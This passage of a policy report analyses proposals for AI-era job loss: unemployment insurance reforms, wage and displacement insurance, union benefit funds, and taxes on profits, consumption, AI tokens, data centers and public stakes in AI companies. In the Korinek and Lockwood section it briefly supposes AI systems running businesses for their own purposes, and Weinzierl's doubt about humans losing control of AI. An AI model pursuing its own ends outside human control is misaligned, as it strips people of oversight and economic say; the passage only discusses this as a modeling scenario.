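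The main addition in 2026 is Transition Wages, which would support workers displaced by technological change while they retrain. Blake reports up to 26 additional weeks and cites a report of income support lasting up to two years. If the program paid the product manager her regular $1,200 a week, 26 more weeks would double her total to $62,400. But someone would have to decide whether technology had displaced her, the kind of judgment that made trade adjustment assistance erratic. The new bill also adds a pilot program of scholarships, a section on which jobs a claimant may refuse, and a change to how unemployment benefits affect the earned income tax credit.

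The bill's sponsors include Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, and NELP has endorsed it, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Wyden released the bill alongside a plan to tax data centers and spend the money on workers.

### Who would pay for higher benefits

State trust funds, and therefore employers, would pay for the higher regular benefits. The 2025 version enforces its standards through the federal tax credit, so employers in a state that refused to adopt them could lose up to $378 per worker a year.

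Replacing three-quarters of pay instead of half would raise uncapped benefits by 50 percent, and the higher cap would raise many capped benefits by more. California was paying benefits at a rate of about $6.8 billion a year in 2025, so the bill would add at least $3 billion a year to its unemployment fund's costs. The fund collects about $5 billion a year and already owes more than $21 billion. A 50 percent increase nationwide would add about $20 billion to this year's $41 billion in regular benefits, before counting any new claimants.

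An earlier draft by Wyden and Bennet included federal money to help state trust funds move to more generous benefits (Senate Finance Committee, 2021). The 2026 bill has no section for that, which is a serious gap for states like California and New York. If a fund had to borrow to pay the higher benefits, employers would repay the loan through the flat federal surcharge, which is largest relative to wages in low-paid jobs.

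### Other bills in Congress

Sen. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposes a larger increase. His proposal would replace at least 75 percent of wages for 26 weeks, funded by an initial $30 billion from the Treasury and then by three new taxes on technology companies, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). If no cap applied, the product manager would collect $2,596 a week, or $67,500 in all. That is $55,800 more than California pays her now, so $30 billion would cover the difference for about 540,000 people like her. The Teamsters' president and a former commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics support the bill, according to Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), but in September it had no cosponsors.

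CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that many of the other bills would pay for training instead of benefits. The U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026), from Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, would set up a national board to support training and education for workers affected by AI, but it would not raise the product manager's $450.

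Republicans have offered little that would pay displaced professionals more. The Republican tax law of 2025 opened Pell Grants, the main federal student aid, to some courses as short as eight weeks. But eligibility depends largely on earlier family income, so someone who had recently earned $180,000 would usually get nothing at first. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, joined Warner in November 2025 on a bill that would make large employers report layoffs they attribute to AI but would not provide any benefits to workers.

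Bipartisan proposals mostly concern administration. NELP's *On the Bipartisan Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity and Improved Administration Framework* welcomed an agreement between Wyden and Mike Crapo, an Idaho Republican, on national standards for access to benefits. The standards included requirements for online claim systems, in-person alternatives and protection against unfair demands for repayment. They would help the many people who fail to collect benefits, including some professionals, but would not change the benefit caps.

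None of the benefit bills has become law. The 2025 version, the U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), was referred to the Finance Committee. Blake thought the new draft was unlikely to pass a Republican Senate, but Democrats won both chambers of Congress and a majority of governorships in November, according to *The First 10 Things Congress Should Do for Working Families* (Harris, 2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills when the new Congress meets in January, and ordinary bills still need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature. Governors and legislatures can raise their own benefit caps without waiting for Congress, as New York and Michigan did.

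### Insurance against displacement

Some proposals would add a new kind of insurance instead of improving unemployment insurance. Robert Litan, an economist at the Brookings Institution, has estimated the cost of one for the AI era, which he calls transition insurance and describes as affordable (Litan (2026), *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*). *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (Brainard, Warren and Litan (2005)), written when companies were moving office work abroad, proposed federal wage insurance for workers displaced by structural change of any kind.

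Whether wage insurance is affordable depends heavily on how it treats high earners. With the same terms as Trade Adjustment Assistance, it would cost about $11 billion a year if it covered a tenth of all layoffs, or roughly $70 for each worker UI covers. If a tenth of the recipients were product managers who took $120,000 jobs and were paid half of their pay cut for two years with no cap, they alone would cost another $11 billion. An affordable plan therefore needs either a payment cap, which leaves high earners underinsured, or premiums that rise with pay.

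Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* would combine federal wage insurance with a national unemployment system that guarantees a baseline benefit and extends benefits when layoffs spike. The baseline would matter most in states like Alabama. The product manager would gain little unless the baseline was well above California's $450, and wage insurance would help her only once she had a new job.

AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) proposes a separate program, AI Displacement Insurance. All workers would have to join, including freelancers, who would contribute with their quarterly taxes. Benefits would depend on a worker's previous earnings, chances of finding work and need for retraining. The plan sets no amounts, so the product manager's benefit could be large or small. Companies that use a lot of AI would pay more into the fund, though the proposal acknowledges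 that this could slow adoption, especially at small firms.

Recipients who earned more than, for example, $400,000 in a year within five years of drawing benefits would also owe the fund part of their income. Few people would reach that threshold. The product manager would have to more than double her old salary, while displaced workers in the Pennsylvania study were earning 25 percent less than expected after five years.

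The Economic Policy Institute is wary of a stand-alone program for AI job loss because of the difficulty of deciding who is eligible, the resources needed and the risk that Congress fails to renew it. Trade adjustment assistance had all three problems. The institute would instead raise and lengthen regular benefits, standardize eligibility, give employers less reason to obstruct claims, redesign services around workers and collect better data on the unemployed. These changes would help the product manager to the extent that they raised the cap, and would still be useful if AI displaced far fewer people than expected.

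### Benefits from a union fund

In *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (2026), Columbia professor Alexander Hertel-Fernandez proposes letting workers choose a certified fund run by a union or worker center instead of the state's. The fund would pay benefits, help with the job search and arrange retraining. Payroll contributions from employers and workers, along with federal subsidies, would finance it, and a state would transfer enough money to cover the benefits of anyone who chose it.

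The idea would change who delivers the benefit more than how much it pays. The product manager would still depend on the state's formula for her basic benefit, although a fund could charge members more for additional services. Hertel-Fernandez favors union funds because unions and worker centers have long experience providing such services and close ties to workers. Running the funds would also give unions new chances to organize, when only about one worker in ten is a member. He also calls for broader reform of UI finances, access and benefits.

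Organizing would be harder in offices, where private-sector unions are rare. Funds would also need to be in place before layoffs started, and a state like California would have to borrow to make the transfers. In a poll by the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published the proposal, at least half of voters supported it after hearing arguments for and against. The result shows some political appeal, but the poll didn't test whether unions could process claims better than state agencies.

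### Whether to raise caps or widen coverage

Policymakers with limited money have to choose between paying current claimants more, paying them for longer, and paying people who now get nothing. The table shows what $1 billion would fund under each option in California.

| Change | Who gains | Extra for each person | People $1 billion would reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the cap from $450 to $1,200 | Product managers who earned $180,000 | $19,500 | about 51,000 |
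| Replace 75 percent of pay | Clerks who earned $50,000 | $7,050 | about 142,000 |
| Add 26 weeks at the present cap | Anyone at the cap who needs a full year of benefits | $11,700 | about 85,000 |
| Pay a $250 allowance for 26 weeks | Graduates and freelancers with no claim | $6,500 | about 154,000 |

Raising the benefit cap helps high earners most because the current cap limits their benefits. Paying benefits for longer gives the clerk and the product manager the same $450 for each additional week, which is worth much more to the clerk.

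Extra weeks of benefits would do little for the product manager. With $40,000 in savings and spending of $1,600 a week, she can last about 32 weeks now. If California paid its present $450 a week for a full year, she could last about 35, because her savings would run out long before the benefits stopped. If it paid $1,200 a week for only 26 weeks, she could last about 44. For a clerk with $10,000 in savings who spends $700 a week, longer benefits and higher benefits would help about equally. Her money would last 40 weeks with longer benefits and 41 with higher ones, compared with 31 now.

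Current data support widening unemployment insurance coverage before raising benefit caps. Openings for young workers have fallen in exposed occupations, while layoffs of experienced staff have not risen, and a higher cap would not help people who were never hired. A fast wave of professional layoffs would strengthen the case for higher caps, partly because these households' spending supports other people's jobs.

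The 2026 bill would do all of these things, but the money would come from different sources. States would pay for the higher caps, and in the 2025 design the federal government would pay for the allowance and the extra weeks. A state worried about its trust fund would have good reason to support wider coverage and oppose a higher cap.

### The main objections

Michael Solon of the Hudson Institute and Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, object to the whole approach. They argue that past efforts to cushion job transitions did little for the workers and raised costs for everyone else, and that such efforts could now idle millions. Some of the evidence on retraining supports them, but the evidence on wage insurance doesn't, since wage insurance brought people back to work sooner.

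Higher benefits probably would lengthen some job searches. If a 1 percent rise in benefits lengthens time out of work by 0.4 percent, a clerk whose weekly benefit rose from $450 to $721 would take about 18 weeks to find a job instead of 15. Her claim would cost about $6,300 more. Roughly a third of that would come from the longer search, and the rest would provide better insurance for the weeks she would have been out of work anyway. The economist Ioana Marinescu argues that such effects are generally limited, and that they matter less if AI makes jobs scarce throughout the economy (Marinescu, in *Resilient by Design*).

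Another objection is that high caps subsidize the well-off. Even at the highest regular state tax rate, a California employer would have to pay tax on the product manager's job for 72 years to cover her $31,200 in benefits, up from 27 years under the current cap. Federal income tax would recover about $6,900 of that if she lost her job in June. But employers of cashiers would still help pay for her benefits, so a state that raises its cap should also tax more of each high salary.

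States would also lose control of their programs. Those that pay little often choose to, to keep employer taxes low, and in 2021 about half the states ended federal pandemic benefits early. Alabama's trust fund could now pay about 317,000 claims in full at the current benefit cap, but only about 61,000 at $19,900 each. Supporters reply that states could still run their own programs and pay more than a national minimum. NELP has also criticized a growing number of states for cutting the number of weeks they pay, which leaves their workers dependent on Congress in a crisis.

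Employers would face higher costs at a bad time if the new rules took effect during a shock. Experience rating raises a firm's taxes after it lays off workers, and higher benefits would make those increases larger. The larger increases might discourage some layoffs, but they could also discourage hiring and give firms another reason to buy software instead.

Supporters are most worried about delay. Wyden and Bennet published a draft in 2021, and the Senate Finance Committee (2023) announced a bill, followed by new versions in 2025 and 2026. Michele Evermore argued in 2023 that states need time to carry out permanent changes while the economy is strong. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) similarly argues that uncertainty about the pace of AI job loss is no excuse for failing to help workers now. That is a good argument for changes that would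 be worth making in any recession, but a weaker one for a costly new program designed around AI.

### Slow, fast and permanent job loss

If displacement is slow, the Jobseeker Allowance and training would do the most good, and automatic extra weeks of benefits might do nothing. If AI raised national unemployment by 0.3 points a year from November's 4.0 percent, the half-point trigger would never apply, and the rate would take five years to reach 5.5 percent.

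Work sharing would also suit a slow shock, and the 2025 version would require every state to offer it. A firm that needs a fifth less work from 100 analysts could cut everyone's hours by a fifth instead of laying off 20. Each analyst would receive a fifth of her weekly benefit, or $240 if the full benefit is $1,200, so the weekly cost to the trust fund would be the same as for 20 layoffs. The firm would keep its staff and could let their number fall as people retired.

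In a fast shock, the higher cap and automatic weeks would be the most useful changes, provided they were already law. A half-point rise in national unemployment, or about 850,000 more people out of work, would trigger 13 extra weeks of benefits nationwide without a vote. Transition Wages, union funds and displacement insurance would be much less reliable, because agencies would have to build them or decide eligibility while claims were surging. Wage insurance would help only as fast as employers elsewhere created jobs.

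Permanent displacement is a different problem because unemployment insurance assumes that most people will return to work. Monroe (2026) of Equitable Growth argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping job losses would require other policies. Marinescu would combine insurance for temporary displacement with an income guarantee for lasting joblessness. A modest guarantee would be more affordable. If a tenth of covered workers never worked again, paying each of them $250 a week would cost about $200 billion a year, while paying $1,200 a week would cost nearly $1 trillion. At $250 a week, the product manager would get $13,000 a year, 7 percent of her old salary.

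Some proposals would offer work instead. A bill from Sen. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland would create temporary paid jobs for the country's 2 million long-term unemployed (Brown (2026), in *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers*). If each job cost $50,000 a year, employing all of them would cost $100 billion a year. Another bill would tax AI use to fund jobs in construction, child care and elder care if the technology caused mass unemployment (Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Public jobs could replace a clerk's income fairly well, but probably not a professional's.

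The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards also suggests letting people choose public employment over benefits. But Edwards (2026) considers health insurance the main obstacle to long-term help, because people who lose a job often have to pay the employer's share of the premium as well as their own. The average family plan cost about $27,000 in 2025, according to the health research organization KFF. That is roughly $520 a week, more than the product manager's entire weekly benefit in California.

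## Proposals to change taxes and build reserves

Better benefits for displaced professionals would cost money just as governments lost the tax on their salaries. Governments could make up the difference by taxing profits, spending or AI more heavily. They could also take shares in AI companies, or save more of the revenue the AI boom is bringing in now.

### Why the best tax depends on the stage

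In the Brookings paper *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue that the right tax depends on how much of the economy AI has taken over. They first divide profit into the normal return, which is the minimum investors need to fund a project, and economic rent, which is anything above that, such as the extra profit a company makes because it has no serious competitors. If investors need 8 percent to build a data center and it earns 20 percent, the rent is 12 percent. Taxing the rent leaves the data center worth building, but taxing the normal return might stop investors from funding it.

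In the first stage, AI takes over much of the work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Taxes on wages then raise less and less, however high the rate. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of output, and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5 and labor's share falls from 60 to 45 percent, the ceiling drops from about 46 to 37 percent of output. The United States collects far less than either amount, so the ceiling itself wouldn't be a problem for a long time.

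Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying more on consumption taxes in this stage, because these raise revenue whether people spend wages or dividends. They show that a constant consumption tax at rate t works like a tax of t/(1 + t) on wages plus a one-time tax at the same rate on existing wealth. A 10 percent consumption tax is like a tax of about 9 percent on both, and it doesn't discourage new investment. They would tax the normal return on capital only as a backup, for example if evasion limited the consumption tax. At any stage, they would heavily tax rents that governments can identify.

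In the second stage, AI systems run businesses and use most of what they earn for their own purposes, so a tax on human consumption would miss much of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax AI's capital directly. In their simplest model, the best rate is about 4 percent a year, the usual estimate of the rate at which people discount the future. A higher rate would give people more now but leave less to tax later.

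Nothing in the current data resembles that second stage. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts that taxation would mean much if humans no longer controlled the AI. He also thinks the first-stage change would be less radical than it sounds, since most rich countries already tax consumption heavily. He worries more about displaced workers and whether people would still accept the economic system as legitimate. He thinks preserving that legitimacy can justify taxing capital owners, even if doing so somewhat reduces investment.

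### What each tax would collect on one lost job

The California analyst's $200,000 job costs her employer $214,339 a year and brings the Treasury $65,412. The table shows what several new taxes would raise each year from the same work if AI that costs $20,000 a year to run replaced her. An AI company with no competitors charges the employer $200,000. If AI companies compete, the price falls to $20,000 and the employer has to pass the saving on to its customers.

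| Change | US company, monopoly price | AI sold at cost | Foreign company, monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax rate up 10 points | $19,400 | $0 | $1,400 |
| Shareholders' gains taxed at 25.9 percent instead of 9 | up to $25,900 | $0 | up to $1,900 |
| 10 percent value-added tax | $21,400 | $21,400 if customers spend what they save, $2,000 if not | $21,400 |
| 3 percent tax on AI revenue | $6,000 | $600 | $6,000 if the US can collect it |
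| Government owns half the AI company | $71,100 | $0 | probably $0 |

The value-added tax row assumes the employer sells to households at a price equal to its old costs. It also leaves out the tax lost when the analyst cuts her own spending.

### Higher taxes on profits and capital gains

Raising the corporate tax is the obvious response if AI companies charge monopoly prices. The tax raised roughly $450 billion in fiscal 2025, so each extra point on the 21 percent rate would bring in at most about $21 billion a year. Restoring the 35 percent rate that applied before 2018 would raise up to $300 billion more a year. If AI replaced a tenth of workers and they had earned twice the average wage, the Treasury would lose about $500 billion a year. Corporate profits would probably grow in that case, though, which would increase revenue from the tax.

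Price and Suresh recommend relying more on corporate taxes and excise taxes (taxes on particular goods or activities). They also want Congress to stop companies from moving intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries. An American AI company can assign its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and then pay the subsidiary for using it. This moves the profit abroad, so the Treasury collects little more than it would from a foreign company.

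Deductions matter as much as the tax rate. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Wyden and Sen. Mark Warner have both proposed ending the immediate deduction for data center equipment. The largest technology companies plan to spend about $700 billion on data centers this year. If half of that spending qualified for the deduction, and companies could deduct only a fifth of it in the first year, they would owe about $59 billion more that year. Most of that gain would be tax collected earlier, because companies would still deduct the rest later.

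By Korinek and Lockwood's reasoning, the immediate deduction is worth keeping because it exempts the normal return and leaves the rent taxable. But if a company also deducts interest on the money it borrowed to buy the servers, the two deductions together can turn the tax into a subsidy. Congress could end the interest deduction, which would make the tax fall mainly on rents.

By Dynan and colleagues' method, taxing shareholders' gains in full at 25.9 percent, instead of an effective 9 percent, would raise the total tax rate on AI rents from 28 to 41 percent. The increase would be smaller in practice, because most shares belong to owners who pay little or none of this tax. Ending the income tax exemption for gains on shares held until death would remove the best reason never to sell, but owners could still defer the tax for decades.

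### A value-added tax

Under a value-added tax (VAT), every business charges tax on its sales and reclaims the tax it paid on its purchases, so the government ends up with a tax on the final price. Suppose the rate is 10 percent and a law firm buys $20,000 of AI services. The firm pays $2,000 in VAT, reclaims it, and charges its clients 10 percent on their bills. If a foreign AI company charges no VAT, the firm has nothing to reclaim, and the Treasury still collects the full tax on the clients' bills. Moving the AI company abroad therefore does not reduce the VAT collected.

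A VAT could raise about $100 billion a year per percentage point if it covered half of the roughly $20 trillion that American households spend annually. At that yield, a 5 percent rate could cover the $500 billion gap, but the rate would have to be somewhat higher in practice because a VAT reduces the wages and profits that other taxes apply to.

Consumers bear the burden of a VAT, including people living on unemployment benefits. If a 10 percent VAT applied to everything the analyst bought, her $450 a week would buy about 9 percent less. Low-paid households would also pay a larger share of their income than high earners, who save more. Congress could offset this by sending everyone a rebate. Dynan and colleagues also mention exempting moderate amounts of consumption so that the tax falls mainly on people with a lot of capital.

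Cheap AI doesn't reduce VAT revenue as long as customers spend the money they save on something else. If total spending falls, VAT revenue falls too. Price and Suresh recommend that the government use monetary or fiscal policy to keep spending up if cheap AI lowers prices across the economy, but cautiously, because doing so could add to the government's debt.

### Taxes on AI use and computing

Most of the proposals in Congress would tax AI itself. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026) catalogs options ranging from taxes on data centers' water to taxes on robots, and doesn't recommend any one of them.

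The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced in August, is the bill that most directly ties an AI tax to jobs. Large AI companies would pay either 2 percent of the value of the tokens they sell or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is higher, according to Osmonbekov. Tokens are the small pieces of text or data that AI models process. Those rates would apply while unemployment was 5 percent or lower and would increase as unemployment rose above that level. The money would go to a new federal agency that would fund public jobs.

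Casar argued in The American Prospect that a tax on AI usage, unlike a corporate tax, works even if employers lay people off before AI companies make a profit. That is a real advantage in a fast shock, but the yield is much less impressive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested a 3 percent tax on model revenue. If taxable AI revenue were $200 billion a year, that rate would raise $6 billion, enough for 120,000 public jobs at $50,000 each. When competition pushes the price of AI down to $20,000, the tax collects less than 1 percent of what the Treasury lost on the analyst. Recovering the full loss would take a rate of more than 300 percent.

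Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when consumers buy them, because a tax on business use adds to costs at every stage of production. But the AI that replaces analysts is nearly always a business purchase, so their tax would miss it. A VAT would still tax the work analysts used to do when a household bought the finished service.

Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that all these proposals face a conflict between slowing AI adoption and raising revenue. A tax high enough to slow adoption shrinks its own base, so a tax that raises serious money probably does little to slow adoption. A tax on the computing used to train models would also raise less as training became more efficient.

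Wyden would tax data centers instead. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) describes a low single-digit percentage tax on data center operators' receipts. A company that runs its own AI in its own data center has no receipts from the center to tax, so for the largest operators the government would estimate a minimum taxable amount from the center's costs plus a markup. Smaller operators would get a discount for older equipment. If a fifth of a center's assets dated from before 2024, its tax would fall by a fifth.

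The staff paper has specific rules for data centers in space but does not settle how to treat those in other countries. Bramwell (2026), in *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers*, reports that Wyden's October proposal kept both the new tax and the removal of some tax breaks.

Another bill, from Rep. Andrea Salinas of Oregon, would charge data centers 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, Leddy reports. That would cover 26 weeks of benefits at $1,200 a week for about 56,000 people, though Salinas has suggested other uses, such as affordable housing and cleaning up hazardous waste.

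### Public ownership

The corporate tax already gives the government something like a 21 percent stake in company profits. Sen. Bernie Sanders wants it to own half of each major AI company. The U.S. Senate bill *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require any company with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts to issue new shares until the government held 50 percent. A company with 1 billion shares would issue another billion, halving existing shareholders' stakes.

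A public fund would hold the shares and could pay out 5 percent of their value each year. If the companies were worth $4 trillion in total, the fund would own $2 trillion and could pay out $100 billion a year, or about $290 per person. But the bill prohibits selling shares to make payouts, and fast-growing companies rarely pay dividends, so it's unclear where the cash would come from in the early years.

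The bill would also cut the value of employees' shares by about half, so California would collect much less income tax on stock pay at companies such as Anthropic. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) notes that the definition could cover many businesses because it isn't limited to companies that sell AI models. Companies would have to separate their AI operations from the rest of their business. The fund's representatives on company boards could also put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit, which might be good policy but could lower the value of the public's stake.

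Dynan and colleagues discuss a milder version, in which the government gradually buys shares. If it bought a broad index of companies, it would not have to define an AI company. They point out that companies work hard to reduce their taxes but have an incentive to increase payments to shareholders, so a public stake might bring in more than a tax at a similar rate. Selling the stake would also be politically harder than cutting a tax.

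Korinek and Lockwood describe public stakes in AI companies as insurance because the stakes pay most if AI transforms the economy and income moves from wages to profit. The stakes offer no protection if competition drives AI profits to zero. In an AI bust, the shares would fall just as California and New York City were losing revenue from the same market. Price and Suresh would consider regulation, special taxes or nationalization only if a few companies were already making windfall profits.

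### Whether to tax AI now or wait

Economic growth does more for the federal budget than any of the AI taxes proposed in Congress would, which is a good reason for caution. If an AI tax that raised $6 billion made the economy just 0.1 percent smaller, the government would lose about as much revenue from its other taxes. Taxing AI early might also drive investment abroad. Tax Foundation analysts cited in Leddy's report warn that ending the immediate deduction for American data centers could do this, and they would rather tax the profits.

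Definitions are also a problem. Casar's bill would tax a company that runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, only if it uses them to cut workforce costs. The government would therefore have to determine why a company has fewer employees, as it did under trade adjustment assistance.

Supporters of early taxes reply that the tax system already favors software over people, since employers pay payroll tax on an analyst but not on the AI that replaces her. Korinek and Lockwood cite research showing that when redistribution is costly, taxing labor-replacing technology can steer companies toward tools that help workers. But this steering stops working once AI has made most labor nearly worthless, so it makes sense only as an early policy.

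Waiting also has drawbacks. Dynan and colleagues note that much of the debate about the China shock came after the damage had become entrenched. They add that if AI enriches a small group of owners, those owners may become powerful enough to block a tax later. Price and Suresh want Congress to plan an income support program with dependable funding before wages fall sharply.

Automatic triggers could reconcile the two sides, but Casar's uses the wrong measure, national unemployment, which could stay below 5 percent while well-paid jobs disappeared if people took worse jobs or stopped looking for work. Dynan and colleagues suggest starting public share purchases when capital's share of income passes a set level. That share is closer to what threatens revenue, although the government often revises income-share figures long after first publishing them.

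Closing the route for shifting profits abroad and ending the exemption for capital gains at death would be worth doing even if AI displaced few people, and neither requires defining AI. The case for a new AI tax is weaker, since the rates now proposed in Congress would raise little money and higher ones would risk slowing growth.

### What states and cities can do alone

States can't run large deficits while they wait for Congress, but they can build reserves beforehand. The New York City Comptroller proposes strict deposit rules that would automatically set aside part of any surge in revenue until reserves reached its 16 percent target. If the city saved half of any revenue growth above 4 percent a year, it would save about $1.7 billion in a year with 8 percent growth. Raising reserves from $7.2 billion to the $13.5 billion target would take nearly four such years, which is too slow if a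 shock arrives in 2027.

Deposit rules would also work better if they covered any revenue above its long-run trend. Rules that California voters approved in 2014 tie part of the state's deposits to unusually high capital gains taxes. Stock pay counts as wages, so much of the AI windfall doesn't trigger those extra deposits.

States can also broaden their tax bases. Most tax a share of a company's profit based on its sales in the state, so Illinois can tax part of a San Francisco AI company's profit, but it gets nothing if the company makes no profit. If Illinois extended its 6.25 percent sales tax to business purchases of AI, a $20,000 subscription would yield $1,250, compared with the roughly $9,800 in income tax the state loses when an analyst is out of work. Chicago already taxes cloud software that businesses lease. Such taxes are easy to collect but raise costs for local firms that compete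 with firms elsewhere.

Another source is the tax breaks that many states give to data centers. In the same report by Leddy, Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute warns against blocking data centers. He expects companies to build them without subsidies and would end the subsidies first.

The best-supported change to unemployment funds is to raise the taxable wage base and index it to wages. If California set its base at half the average wage, about $46,800, and charged 2 percent, an employer would owe $936 a year for a product manager and $300 for a part-time cashier, compared with up to $434 for each now. The fund would depend somewhat more on professional jobs, but it would have more money when a shock began.

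### Steady revenue or progressive taxes

California could make its revenue steadier by taxing high earners less and everyone else more. For example, an analyst earning $200,000 pays the state about $14,400, and three workers earning $50,000 each pay about $1,000 apiece. If the analyst loses her job, the state loses 83 percent of the tax from these four people. A flat tax of about 5 percent would raise the same $17,400, and the state would lose 57 percent of it if she lost her job. But each of the lower-paid workers would pay nearly $1,500 more every year, even in years when nobody lost a job.

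A large reserve lets a state keep its progressive tax despite swings in revenue, but it can't permanently replace the revenue from salaries that never return. The reserve needs deposit rules that hold in good years, when legislators would rather spend the money, and California would have to start saving while it already expects deficits. Higher taxes on the very rich don't solve these problems. Dynan and colleagues describe a California proposal to tax billionaires 5 percent of their wealth over five years, but billionaires' fortunes rise and fall with the market, and they can move away.
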